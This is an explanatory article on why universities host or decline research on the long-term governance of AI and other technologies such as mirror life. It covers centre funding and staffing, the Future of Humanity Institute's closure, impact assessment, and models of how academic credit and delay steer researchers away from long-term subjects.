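# Academic incentives and university support for research on the long-term governance of technology

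## What long-term technology governance research is and how universities are organised

Long-term technology governance research is the study of how advanced technologies may affect society over decades or longer, and of the rules and institutions that could shape those effects. Most recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Earlier researchers asked similar questions about automation, genetics and nanotechnology. Universities have supported the work on and off since the 1960s. Harvard opened a programme on technology and society in 1964, and two Oxford institutes that studied humanity's long-run future closed in 2024 and 2025. Whether a university supports such research depends partly on what the research involves and partly on who inside the university can approve it.

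Some research on long-term technology governance concerns who should control a technology that is still being developed. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a treaty organisation to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The organisation would be modelled on Intelsat, the body through which governments once jointly ran communications satellites. Nine countries would found it. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone, but a major decision such as deploying a model would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The author is sure that many of these specifics are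 wrong, but wrote them down because political opinion could shift suddenly and leaders would then need a design quickly.

Other researchers ask whether a particular technology should be made at all. One example is mirror life, which would consist of organisms whose molecules all have the opposite handedness to those in nature. Immune systems and microbial predators evolved to recognise natural bacteria, so they might miss mirror bacteria entirely. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the capacity to create such organisms is at least a decade away, and *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) still calls them hypothetical. Scientists had discussed the danger informally for decades, but the first thorough assessment came in December 2024, when 38 of them published an analysis in *Science*. The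 governance problem is deciding where research should stop, and some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, which would build mirror proteins. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggested starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare for stronger action by governments.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask the broader question of what would keep economies and governments serving people once they no longer need people's labour. Citizens steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the systems also serve citizens because they depend on them. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to give them a voice. That reason would be much weaker if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits. The argument rests on the large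 assumption that AI will replace human thinking in nearly all tasks, and no earlier technology offers a test case. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this loss of human influence.

This research needs a fair amount of technical knowledge, but it is not engineering. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford, distinguishes AI safety research, which deals with how to build the systems, from governance research, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use them. Similarly, a chemist could make a mirror ribosome without having a view on whose permission should be required.

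It also differs from ordinary policy advice, mainly in its deadlines and its clients. Cook and Vaupel (1985), in *What Policy Analysts Do*, illustrate policy analysis with a staff memo on whether to dedicate federal liquor and tobacco taxes to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The memo matters to one decision-maker for days or weeks, needs no mathematics beyond division, and is not publishable. In a note printed alongside Cook and Vaupel, Robert Behn wrote, "If you do not have a client, you are not doing policy analysis." Later definitions also require a client, and Hanushek, in *The Policy Research Markets*, adds that the client is the first judge of whether the work was useful. University policy scholars also do slower work, such as a monograph on natural gas prices or a statistical study of the drinking age, but Cook and Vaupel expected even that to stay relevant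 for only a few years.

The same people often work on both long-term and current problems. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford and became an independent non-profit in 2021, studies extreme risks that may be some way off and also helps governments and companies with decisions they face now.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described the difficulty behind these questions in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

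A new technology's effects are hard to predict at first because they depend on what people make with it and how they rearrange their lives around it. The technology becomes harder to control later because each year of use adds firms, workers and customers with a stake in carrying on. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, gives the example of cars: Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, applies the same trade-off to the timing of AI rules. Acting early is easy but uncertain, while waiting brings clarity but makes action increasingly difficult.

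The dilemma is much more severe in some cases than in others. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, a new machine may cause harm in a familiar way, such as through smoke from combustion, and then regulators know roughly what to look for. When the research itself is dangerous, governments have unusual leverage because they fund much of it and the scientists involved know one another. Mirror life fits that description fairly well, but AI does not. The article groups AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities, so a rule based on the name can easily miss the danger.

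People who accept the dilemma disagree about how to respond. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two options, which are to keep regulation flexible enough to change as knowledge arrives or to try to predict early on what futures a technology might bring. Collingridge focused mostly on flexibility. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite him more often than they engage with his arguments. They explain that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer designs whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix, and to be wary of huge, capital-intensive systems that take years to build. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) instead questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power, given how science and industry now work. The choice between flexibility and prediction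 matters for researchers because they can study how to keep decisions reversible using evidence from existing institutions, but can't check a forecast for 2050 until then.

For researchers who work at the early end of the dilemma, the evidence that would settle an argument may arrive after they have retired, and sometimes it never arrives in a usable form. In the 1970s biologists paused recombinant DNA research (the splicing of genes from different organisms), tightened their laboratory rules and resumed work, and no catastrophe followed. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this may reflect good risk management or just luck. If experts cannot agree on that case after forty years, a hiring committee will struggle to judge a warning made three years ago.

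The work also belongs to no single discipline, because the effects it studies involve biology or computing as well as markets, laws and habits. Dafoe's agenda covers measuring AI progress, inequality, public opinion, international security and moral values. Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI governance* (2023), likewise describes a community that draws on "diverse bodies of research". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, lists about 400 open questions, some technical and some institutional. The team says many of them are still a step or two away from being well-scoped projects, so a doctoral student could not simply pick one of those and start.

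The benefits of an innovation tend to come at once and go to identifiable buyers and sellers, while the harms tend to come later and fall on everybody. Dafoe attributes the neglect of AI governance partly to this, because much of the harm would cross borders and generations, and future generations cannot commission research. However, Dafoe also wrote in 2018 that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for guidance, and philanthropists pay for some of the research. Philanthropists are still not clients in Behn's sense, because they don't need the answer for a decision they are about to make.

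### Departments, centres and money

A university's permanent units are its departments, which teach, award degrees and appoint professors in a discipline such as economics or philosophy. A research centre forms around a subject, usually with outside money, and borrows most of its professors from departments. Stanford's policy *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* (1982, last revised in 2007) treats centres that span several of its schools as exceptions to the normal way of organising research. Such a centre must have a tenured director. It cannot admit students or confer degrees, can offer courses for credit only jointly with a department, and typically has no professorships of its own. Stanford reviews each centre periodically and warns founders not to assume it will be permanent.

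Other American universities have similar rules. Under the University of Louisville's *Establishment and Review of Centers and Institutes* (2025), the trustees must approve the opening or closing of a centre, and its employees' jobs may depend on the centre staying open.

American universities grant tenure, a permanent academic post, after a probation of about six years. A fixed-term contract ends on a set date unless the employer renews it. Britain has no exact equivalent of tenure. In 1988 Parliament allowed universities to make newly appointed academics redundant, and a British lecturer now normally holds an open-ended contract. Fixed-term contracts are also common in Britain. Fitzmaurice (2026), in *HEC Discussion Paper*, counts 71,715 fixed-term academics in 2023–24, about 29% of the 246,930 academics reported for that year in Times Higher Education's *Number of academics working in the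 UK falls for first time*. About a fifth of British academic posts in 2024–25 were for research only, according to Times Higher Education's *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*. Centres rely heavily on people in these research-only posts, who bring in no teaching income to support them when a grant ends.

Research money comes mostly as grants or gifts. Before making a grant, a funder usually asks for peer review, in which other researchers in the field read the proposal and advise on whether it is sound and worth the cost. Journals review articles in the same way. The university takes part of the grant as overhead, to cover buildings, administration and other shared costs. American universities have long negotiated their overhead rates with the federal government. A British university calculates the full economic cost of a project, and the public research councils normally pay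 80% of it. Private foundations in both countries often pay less towards overhead than public funders. A restricted gift is a donation that the university may spend only on the purpose agreed with the donor, and it can be made without peer review.

### One proposal's route through the offices

Suppose a political scientist called Brandt has a three-year research contract at a centre in an American university. She wants $600,000 to study who should have the authority to stop work on mirror bacteria, and she hopes to hire an immunologist and a lawyer.

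The centre's director likes the idea, but Brandt may not be allowed to apply for funding. Stanford's *Academic Policies Pertaining to Sponsored Project Proposals* let only members of its Academic Council, broadly its professors, apply for outside funding without permission. Stanford's *Get a PI Waiver* (2020) explains that whoever leads a grant sets the intellectual direction of the research and trains graduate students. Academic staff need permission from the department chair, the school's dean and, in some cases, the Dean of Research. Columbia University's *PI Eligibility for Sponsored Projects* also requires a chair and a dean to approve anyone outside the eligible grades who would lead a project alone. So Brandt has to persuade the chair of a department that didn't hire her, or find a professor willing to be the project's formal leader.

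With that signature, Brandt can go to the research office. At Florida State University, as is usual, faculty members start a proposal but the university submits it in its own name, and the funder's agreement will be with the university. The office also adds overhead. At an illustrative rate of 50%, Brandt's $600,000 becomes a request for $900,000. If she applies to a foundation that pays only 15%, the university receives $90,000 for its shared costs instead of $300,000, and a dean has to decide whether to accept the $210,000 shortfall.

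The funder now looks for reviewers. Few people can judge both whether Brandt has understood infection, as an immunologist could, and whether her treaty is sound, as an international lawyer could. Each reviewer may therefore mark the proposal down for saying too little about their own field. Brandt could avoid this by finding a donor, but then the university's gift office and senior managers must agree to the terms, including what happens to the staff when the money runs out.

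Even with the money, Brandt cannot hire anyone unless the host faculty, meaning the department or faculty that legally employs the centre's staff, approves the posts and issues the contracts. The host can refuse. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, its host, the Oxford philosophy faculty, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. If Brandt's host agrees, the immunologist and the lawyer get contracts that end with the grant. In Britain they would have a little more protection, because an employee who has spent four years on successive fixed-term contracts becomes permanent unless the employer can justify an exception. The university can still make that person redundant once the funding stops.

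Brandt might try to make the work last by founding her own centre. Stanford would ask why no existing school could house it, how it would affect the departments of participating professors, how it would cover its costs over three to five years, and what would happen if the outside money never came. It would also require a tenured director, so Brandt could not fill that role.

Brandt needs a permanent post, and a centre generally cannot give her one. NEOMED's *Centers and Institutes*, the policy of a medical university in Ohio, states that its centres do not grant tenure. She therefore needs a department to choose her. In the United States, the department's professors vote on the case, scholars elsewhere write letters about her publications, and the dean, the provost and usually the trustees confirm the result. In Britain, an appointment panel chooses among candidates for a post that the faculty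 has already agreed to fund. A political science department in either country will ask whether she can teach its courses and whether political scientists admire her articles, but she has spent three years writing with an immunologist.

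## Why universities take on this research and why they decline it

A university has reasons separate from a department's to want or avoid work like Brandt's. The work can bring in money and influence with governments, but it can also embarrass the university, and few of the university's own experts can judge it.

### What a university gains

The most obvious benefit to universities is outside money. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project, with funding from the donor James Martin. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024).

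British universities can also earn public money from research that changes something outside academia. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national exercise that scores each university's research by subject. *REF 2029 Town Hall* (Corradi, Emmett and Piotrowski, 2026) explains that it guides about £2 billion of block grants a year, and that engagement and impact will make up 25% of each subject's score in the 2029 round. Assessors judge impact from short case studies. A department with the equivalent of 50 full-time staff must submit four, so each case decides about 6% of its score, and one researcher whose work changed a law can noticeably raise that score.

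Long-term governance research has done well enough by this test for universities to keep submitting it. Oxford submitted the work of the institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, on threats to human survival to the REF in *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*. Oxford's philosophers submitted the institute's work again in the 2021 round in *AI*, which cites 250,000 sales of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, evidence to parliamentary committees and an influence on Open Philanthropy's decision to fund AI safety. In the same round, Cambridge's *Existential Risk* described the political work of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

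Universities write these case studies to win money, so they claim as much influence as they can. Oxford credits Bostrom's testimony with a House of Lords committee's call for more doctoral places in AI, but such committees hear many witnesses. Cambridge has better evidence for one of its claims. Its researchers supervised and helped write a 2018 paper recommending a parliamentary group for future generations, then set up the group with MPs and peers. The group's coordinator wrote that it would not exist without their research.

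However, the REF rewards a university more for having employed such people than for keeping them. A university can claim credit for research that staff did while they worked there, even if they have since left. For the 2029 round, the research can date from as early as 2008 and the impact from as late as July 2028. Oxford could probably still claim credit in 2029 for research done at the institute it closed in 2024.

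This research may also appeal to universities because, as Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, universities cannot compete with private laboratories, which have more data, computing power and engineers. They suggest that universities act instead as independent judges of knowledge and as a counterweight to private interests. Governance research fits that role and costs far less than training a large model. However, Chesterman and Loy also point out that companies' leading models are increasingly closed to outside scrutiny, which makes this research harder to do.

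### What a university risks

When the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were planning the Cambridge centre in 2012, Price said some of its subjects looked "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. Price recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) that they decided to use Cambridge's good name to make neglected risks respectable. The university therefore puts its reputation behind a subject first and benefits only if the subject turns out to deserve it.

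Price thinks some subjects are caught in a "reputation trap", where scientists who take a discredited idea seriously become suspect themselves. Most competent people therefore stay away, and hardly anyone re-examines the evidence. He mentions Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who were ridiculed for tracing stomach ulcers to a bacterium and later won a Nobel Prize. Researchers could test the ulcer claim on patients, but they can't run a trial to test claims about human extinction.

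Price's main example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful energy near room temperature. It also illustrates what a university might fear. In 2015 he wrote that fraud or a large measurement error seemed increasingly unlikely to explain the results from one inventor's reactor. In 2022 he still classed the field as maverick science. Price accepts that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded, but he argues that wrongly dismissing a warning about a catastrophe is so harmful that universities should tolerate many false alarms. However, a head of department has to answer for those false alarms, even though everyone shares the benefit of a correct warning.

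A large gift also creates work for the host faculty. At its peak, the Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 staff inside a philosophy faculty, some working on computing and biosecurity. Much of the £13.3 million was still unspent when the institute closed, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and its later freeze. He also reports that getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg worked at the institute and admits his history is not unbiased. Still, the emails help explain the faculty's reluctance as well as the institute's frustration, since someone in an office meant for running a philosophy department had to deal with them.

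The host must also vouch for work that its professors may not understand. Outside academics sat on the institute's appointment panels, so successful candidates needed publications those academics could follow. Senior candidates from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible to appoint. Insisting on familiar credentials excludes some of the people the subject needs, but a faculty that waives them has to trust the centre's judgement. Critics have reason to worry about waiving them. *Democratising Risk*, a critique from within the study of existential risk, calls for high standards because the field is ambitious and could affect many lives.

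### The argument from longevity and independence

Despite these risks, some academics think that universities suit long-term research better than other organisations do, because universities last, tenure protects people who ask unpopular questions, and professors don't depend on sales or elections. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues much of this case in *Saving Academics from Themselves* (2026), where he writes that companies plan for the next quarter and politicians for the next election, while Harvard has a 50-year plan for its Allston campus. However, a campus plan doesn't determine what people will study there.

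Munger's better examples are datasets. Varieties of Democracy rates countries' political systems, the Penn World Tables compare national incomes, and the American national election surveys record voters' opinions. These exist because academics committed to measuring the same thing in the same way over long periods. Munger argues that almost no company has a reason to do that, and that a government can politicise its data or stop paying for inconvenient research.

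These datasets are good evidence that universities can keep a long project going, but weaker evidence that they will support research about the distant future. Each new release of a dataset gives hundreds of researchers something to publish, while a study of who should control mirror bacteria in 2050 may have few users for years. Munger himself says academic incentives already work against long-term projects, because academics must publish more papers and publish them earlier in their careers.

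Cutler and Glaeser (2026), in *How Have Universities Survived for Nearly a Millenium*, trace universities' longevity to their origins as teachers' guilds. In their account, universities still give professors unusual freedom, which attracts people with a taste for knowledge, and those people and their donors have been able to remake universities in ways that firms rarely manage. The law blogger profmadison, in *News*, doubts that this largely American model applies everywhere. Levine (2024) argues instead that the American research university persists, despite its inefficiency, because it meets a need in the country's political culture. On either account, a university's survival does not depend on its being good at long-term research. If Cutler and Glaeser are right, universities survive partly by changing what they do, so their survival does not ensure that any particular subject will continue.

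An old university can drop a subject quickly. In Harvard Magazine's *This is How Universities Die* (2025), the historian William Kirby describes how Tsinghua University in Beijing became an engineering polytechnic under state plans in 1952. It lost its schools of law, agriculture, and sciences and humanities, and their staff moved to various other institutions. Tsinghua survived to celebrate its centenary in 2011, but its survival did not protect those schools. On a smaller scale, the Future of Humanity Institute closed after 19 years at the University of Oxford, which is more than 900 years old.

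Tenure protects unpopular inquiry, but most academics don't have it. The share of American academics with tenure fell from almost half in 1975 to 25% in 2015, according to RANE's *As Academic Freedom Teeters, Will the Old Become New Again?* (2018). Tenured professors also have a say in who joins them. *Faculty Privilege* (2023) describes American professors' combination of job security and authority over appointments as exceptional, and perhaps unique. The same system can therefore protect a professor who takes up a strange subject and let that professor's colleagues keep others out. Tenure's effects on what academics choose to study depend heavily on when in their careers they receive it.

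The Future of Humanity Institute chose not to give most of its researchers this protection. It hired them on contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30%. Sandberg defends the policy, arguing that university employees are so difficult to dismiss that short contracts were the only way to risk hiring unusual people who might not work out. This is a reasonable way to start a field, but it meant that the institute's independence depended mainly on its donors and its director.

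Universities depend less directly on sales and elections than companies and governments do, but they still need money and political permission. Legal scholars Daniel Hemel and David Pozen, whom profmadison quotes, note that politicians appoint most trustees of American public universities. Private universities face political pressure too, and Kirby calls the Trump administration's campaign against Harvard an attempt to destroy its autonomy. Donors' preferences can matter as much as politicians'. Even public research grants can draw a centre away from its purpose. The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, and in its early years staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money.

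Munger also values universities for being slow, because slow institutions can steady a society when other things are speeding up. He estimates that a doctorate takes six years and tenure another six to eight. On those figures, someone who began a doctorate on AI policy in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, would get tenure in 2032 at the earliest, by which time the technology will have changed several times.

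University researchers can move fast when they already have posts and funding. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, staff at the Future of Humanity Institute set up a forecasting project that advised several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Hiring and reorganisation are much slower. A contributor to Harvard Magazine's *Is Harvard Complacent?* observed that Harvard found it easier to help develop a COVID-19 vaccine than to change its departmental structure. A university's ability to respond to a fast-moving technology therefore depends heavily on whether it has already hired the right people.

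### Publication counts and the claim of neglect

Advocates of this research have long said that universities neglect it. A well-known bar chart in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) compares how many academic papers a search of Scopus, a database of publications, returned in August 2012 for "human extinction", "dung beetle", "star trek" and "zinc oxalate". Human extinction had the fewest results, and Bostrom called it striking that such an important subject received so little attention.

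Bostrom had made a similar comparison with snowboarding, and Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* replied that if a topic exists, somebody will make it their life's work. The reply is partly fair. Dung beetles are plentiful and easy to study, and papers about them reduce research on extinction only if the same people or money could have gone to either.

A count of papers that contain the phrase "human extinction" misses papers on nuclear winter or engineered viruses that never use it, and includes papers that mention it in passing. The count also can't show how many papers there should be, because that depends on whether another paper would teach anybody anything. Still, Bostrom's chart makes it hard to believe that academics divide their attention according to what is at stake.

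Newer counts need a baseline because academic publishing has grown so much. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that annual publications in information and computer science rose 72%, from 475,933 in 2019 to 818,642 in 2024. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose tenfold, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. Almost any topic in AI will have more papers than it did ten years ago, so its share of all papers is more informative than its raw count.

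*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers at mainstream AI venues and three ethics venues, and found that the number on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The total number of accepted papers roughly tripled over the same period. If safety had kept its 2020 share, it would have had about 100 papers in 2025, so most of the increase came from a shift in what researchers study. AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. Another survey, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), found that safety and robustness grew fastest of the topics it tracked.

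These figures make it hard to describe AI safety as neglected within computing, but they are much weaker evidence about governance. A count of conference papers would leave out a law review article on an AI treaty or a think tank's report on mirror life. *Democratising Risk* describes the wider study of existential risk as a relatively small field that has expanded considerably over about ten years, with hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists.

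Bostrom warned that new money might go mostly to risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. The growth of AI safety partly supports this, since 97% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* appeared at mainstream venues rather than ethics venues. But he also listed superintelligent machines among the subjects that disciplines would find inconvenient, and computer scientists have taken up at least the technical side of that problem.

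### Whether the claims can be tested

Some academics think the subject deserved its neglect because claims about the distant future cannot meet ordinary academic standards. Bostrom reports an informal poll, mainly of academic experts on catastrophic risks, whose median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Survival to 2100 would not show whether that estimate was accurate, and nobody could check it after an extinction. Bostrom concedes that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement and that no rigorous statistical method can give precise probabilities for the largest risks.

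The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics organisation, compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that even a doubter should believe in God because hell would be so terrible. By the same logic, even a very unlikely catastrophe can justify almost any amount of research if it is large enough. Fuller also doubts that humans are powerful enough to wipe themselves out, or too weak to recover from their mistakes. But this too is a confident claim about events that have never happened, so it has the same problem as the forecasts he criticises.

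Bostrom replies that people must act on some estimate whether or not anyone can test it. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, staying out is sensible even if the cave is empty. Governments already reason this way. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century, when it weighed costs to future generations.

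Researchers also have some methods for events without precedent. The simplest uses how long humans have survived. If natural hazards had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, the chance of our species lasting 200,000 years would be about two in a billion, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. Sandberg describes how Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used evidence of this kind to set an upper limit on natural extinction risk. The method needs care because people can only look back on a history they survived, which can make past dangers seem rarer than they were. It also can't be used to estimate the risk from AI or mirror life, which have no track record.

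Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked on a different problem, which is that a reassuring calculation may be mistaken. Suppose analysis A says that catastrophe X is very unlikely. The overall probability of X is then:

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, that possibility alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. The calculation uses ordinary probability theory, and it is a useful warning against trusting very small numbers. A sceptic can fairly object that both 1 in 1,000 figures are guesses.

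Where there are no data at all, the Cambridge centre has used structured expert elicitation, a way of consulting experts that is designed to limit bias. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the experts have. Science has to balance producing results steadily against trying out new ideas, and Currie (2024) argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science* that research on unprecedented events should be organised to favour new ideas. A university could accept that argument and still want a way to judge which new ideas are good.

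These methods can make a forecast more rigorous but cannot confirm it, so the sceptics have a strong case against precise predictions of extinction, but a much weaker one against research on how institutions have behaved. A political scientist can study whether laboratories obeyed the pause in recombinant DNA research, or whether members of Intelsat kept their promises, and a faculty can judge the result as it would any other institutional history.

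## How academic credit steers researchers' choice of subject

A university can agree to host long-term governance research, but its academics mostly choose their own subjects. To get their next post, they need academic credit (publications, citations, prizes and reputation). A political scientist who spends three years on the governance of mirror bacteria gives up the articles on elections she could have written instead. The effect on her career depends on how much credit each subject brings, how soon it arrives and how many other people share it.

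### The priority rule

Credit for a scientific result normally goes to whoever establishes it first. The sociologist Robert Merton described this priority rule in 1957 while trying to explain why otherwise dignified scientists fought bitterly over who had discovered something. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that scientists now establish priority by publishing in a peer-reviewed journal, and gain more credit if the journal is prestigious and others cite the article. The reward is mainly the respect of others in their field, and any money usually follows from that.

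The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). On his account, scientists get credit for what they achieve, not for effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement. A team that finishes a week later gets no credit, however good its work. Strevens argues that this makes sense because a second discovery of the same thing adds almost no benefit to society.

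The rule that credit goes to whoever establishes a result first suits a race to find the structure of a molecule better than it suits research on long-term governance. It is hard to say when somebody has "established" that a treaty on mirror life should work in a particular way. Readers may not see why the proposal matters until a crisis comes, and by then somebody else may have proposed the same thing.

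In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's well-known proof about quantum mechanics, and hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, after a new theory had made its importance obvious, and he got the credit. Rubin and Schneider use this case in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* to argue that no central body awards scientific prestige. Each scientist credits the person they first hear about, so a discovery made before others see its importance can easily be credited to someone else. Someone who warns about a technology twenty years early also risks losing the credit to a later researcher.

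### Why researchers don't all crowd into one subject

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community could keep some people working on the less promising ideas. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of something like tinker toys. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. If they all choose it for that reason, they will never find the structure in a case where only model-building would have worked.

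Kitcher then imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. A chemist's chance is therefore:

chance of the prize = probability that the method succeeds with n people ÷ n

As more chemists use crystallography, each one's chance of winning the prize falls, and eventually a selfish chemist does better by switching to model-building. In Kitcher's simplest case, a few chemists are enough to give a method most of its maximum chance of success, and the chemists then divide roughly in proportion to those maximums. If the maximum were 60% for crystallography and 30% for model-building, about two-thirds of them would use crystallography. Selfish chemists can therefore serve the community better than chemists who each choose the method the evidence favors.

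Strevens built on this model to ask which way of sharing out credit works best. According to *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011), he compared the priority rule with a scheme that rewards scientists for how much they add to their own project's chance of success. Under the priority rule, people on a losing project get nothing, so more people choose the project with the better prospects. Strevens concluded that this brings the community closer to the best division of labour, while still leaving some people on the less promising project.

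### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten researchers can each join a conventional programme or a long-term one, and success in either is equally valuable. With n members, the conventional programme succeeds with probability n/(n + 2) and the long-term programme with probability n/(n + 6). With five members each, the conventional programme has a 71% chance of success and the long-term programme has a 45% chance. If a programme succeeds, its members share one unit of credit equally.

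Dividing each probability by n gives the expected credit per person, which is 1/(n + 2) in the conventional programme and 1/(n + 6) in the long-term one. If c people choose the conventional programme, 10 − c choose the other, and nobody gains by moving when the two amounts are equal:

1/(c + 2) = 1/(10 − c + 6)

This gives c + 2 = 16 − c, so c = 7. Seven researchers join the conventional programme and three join the long-term one.

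The community would do better with an even split. Adding the two probabilities gives the number of successes it can expect on average:

| Conventional and long-term members | Expected credit each, conventional | Expected credit each, long-term | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.083 | no members | 0.83 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 1.11 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.143 | 0.091 | 1.17 |

The even split would not last, because a member of the long-term programme could raise her expected credit from 0.091 to 0.125 by switching. But a 7 to 3 split loses only about 5% of the expected successes, so up to this point the credit system works fairly well.

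Delay does much more damage. Suppose only half of the long-term programme's credit arrives before the researchers face a career review, and they ignore the rest. The first person to join that programme can now expect 1/14 of a unit (0.071), which is less than the 1/12 (0.083) expected from staying with nine colleagues in the conventional programme. All ten therefore choose the conventional programme, and expected successes fall to 0.83.

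Even a smaller delay would have some effect. If less than 90% of the long-term credit arrives in time, one of the long-term programme's three members gains by leaving, and if less than 58% arrives in time, nobody joins. In this example, researchers abandon the programme even though they all know its true chance of success and none of them thinks it less valuable.

### What the models assume

The even split is best only because each success is valuable on its own. If the two programmes were independent routes to the same answer, one success would be enough, and the best division would be the same 7 to 3 split that self-interest produces. Kitcher's chemists are in roughly that position, since they need to find the structure only once. But a good study of elections doesn't make up for the lack of one on mirror life.

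The example also assumes that academic credit matches social value. If society valued a long-term success twice as much as a conventional one but academics gave both the same credit, the best split would be 3 to 7. The researchers would still divide 7 to 3, because their credit would be unchanged. People who think the long-run future is badly neglected are in effect claiming something like this, and the model can't show whether they are right.

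Researchers in these models also know how many people are working on each project and how likely it is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg tested this assumption by simulating 500 scientists and two projects with equal rewards and equal maximum chances of success, one of which needed more people. Each scientist could see only what colleagues within a certain distance were doing, with distance representing how easily people communicate. When everyone could see everyone, most worked on the harder project, as they should have. When they could see about half as far, most chose the easier one, and with a still narrower view nobody worked on the harder one. Someone who can't see how crowded the easy project is will overestimate how much one more person would add to it.

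In another set of runs, the simulated scientists disagreed about how easy the projects were. Between 1% and 12% of them ended up on the wrong project, which was usually the easier one but was the harder one when there were only 50 scientists. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real communities have anything like the information that Kitcher and Strevens assumed. Their doubt seems right for long-term governance, where a lawyer may have little idea how many biologists are working on the same danger.

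Kitcher also identified a problem with methods that achieve little until enough people use them. In a large community, a lone researcher who switches to such a method has almost no chance of success, so everyone can get stuck on the popular method even though a group could gain by switching together. He suggested that the head of a laboratory could solve this by taking several junior researchers along. A centre for long-term governance could do much the same by hiring ten people at once, although they would not receive credit any sooner.

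Finally, the models leave out people who will accept less credit because they care about the subject. Such people clearly exist, and they would shift the split towards the long-term programme, as would researchers with permanent posts, who can wait longer for credit.

### How long unusual work waits for credit

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured how quickly unusual papers gain recognition. They tracked citations over 14 years to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They counted an article as novel if it cited journals that no earlier article had cited together, and scored it higher the further apart those journals were. Only 11% of the articles were novel by this definition. They called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

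Highly novel articles were risky and often slow to succeed. Their citation counts varied 15% more than those of comparable articles, and their odds of becoming one of the most cited 1% in their field were 40% higher. But in the first three years after publication they were less likely than ordinary articles to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage. Funders commonly judge articles by their citations over two or three years, so they may be assessing novel work during the period when it does worst.

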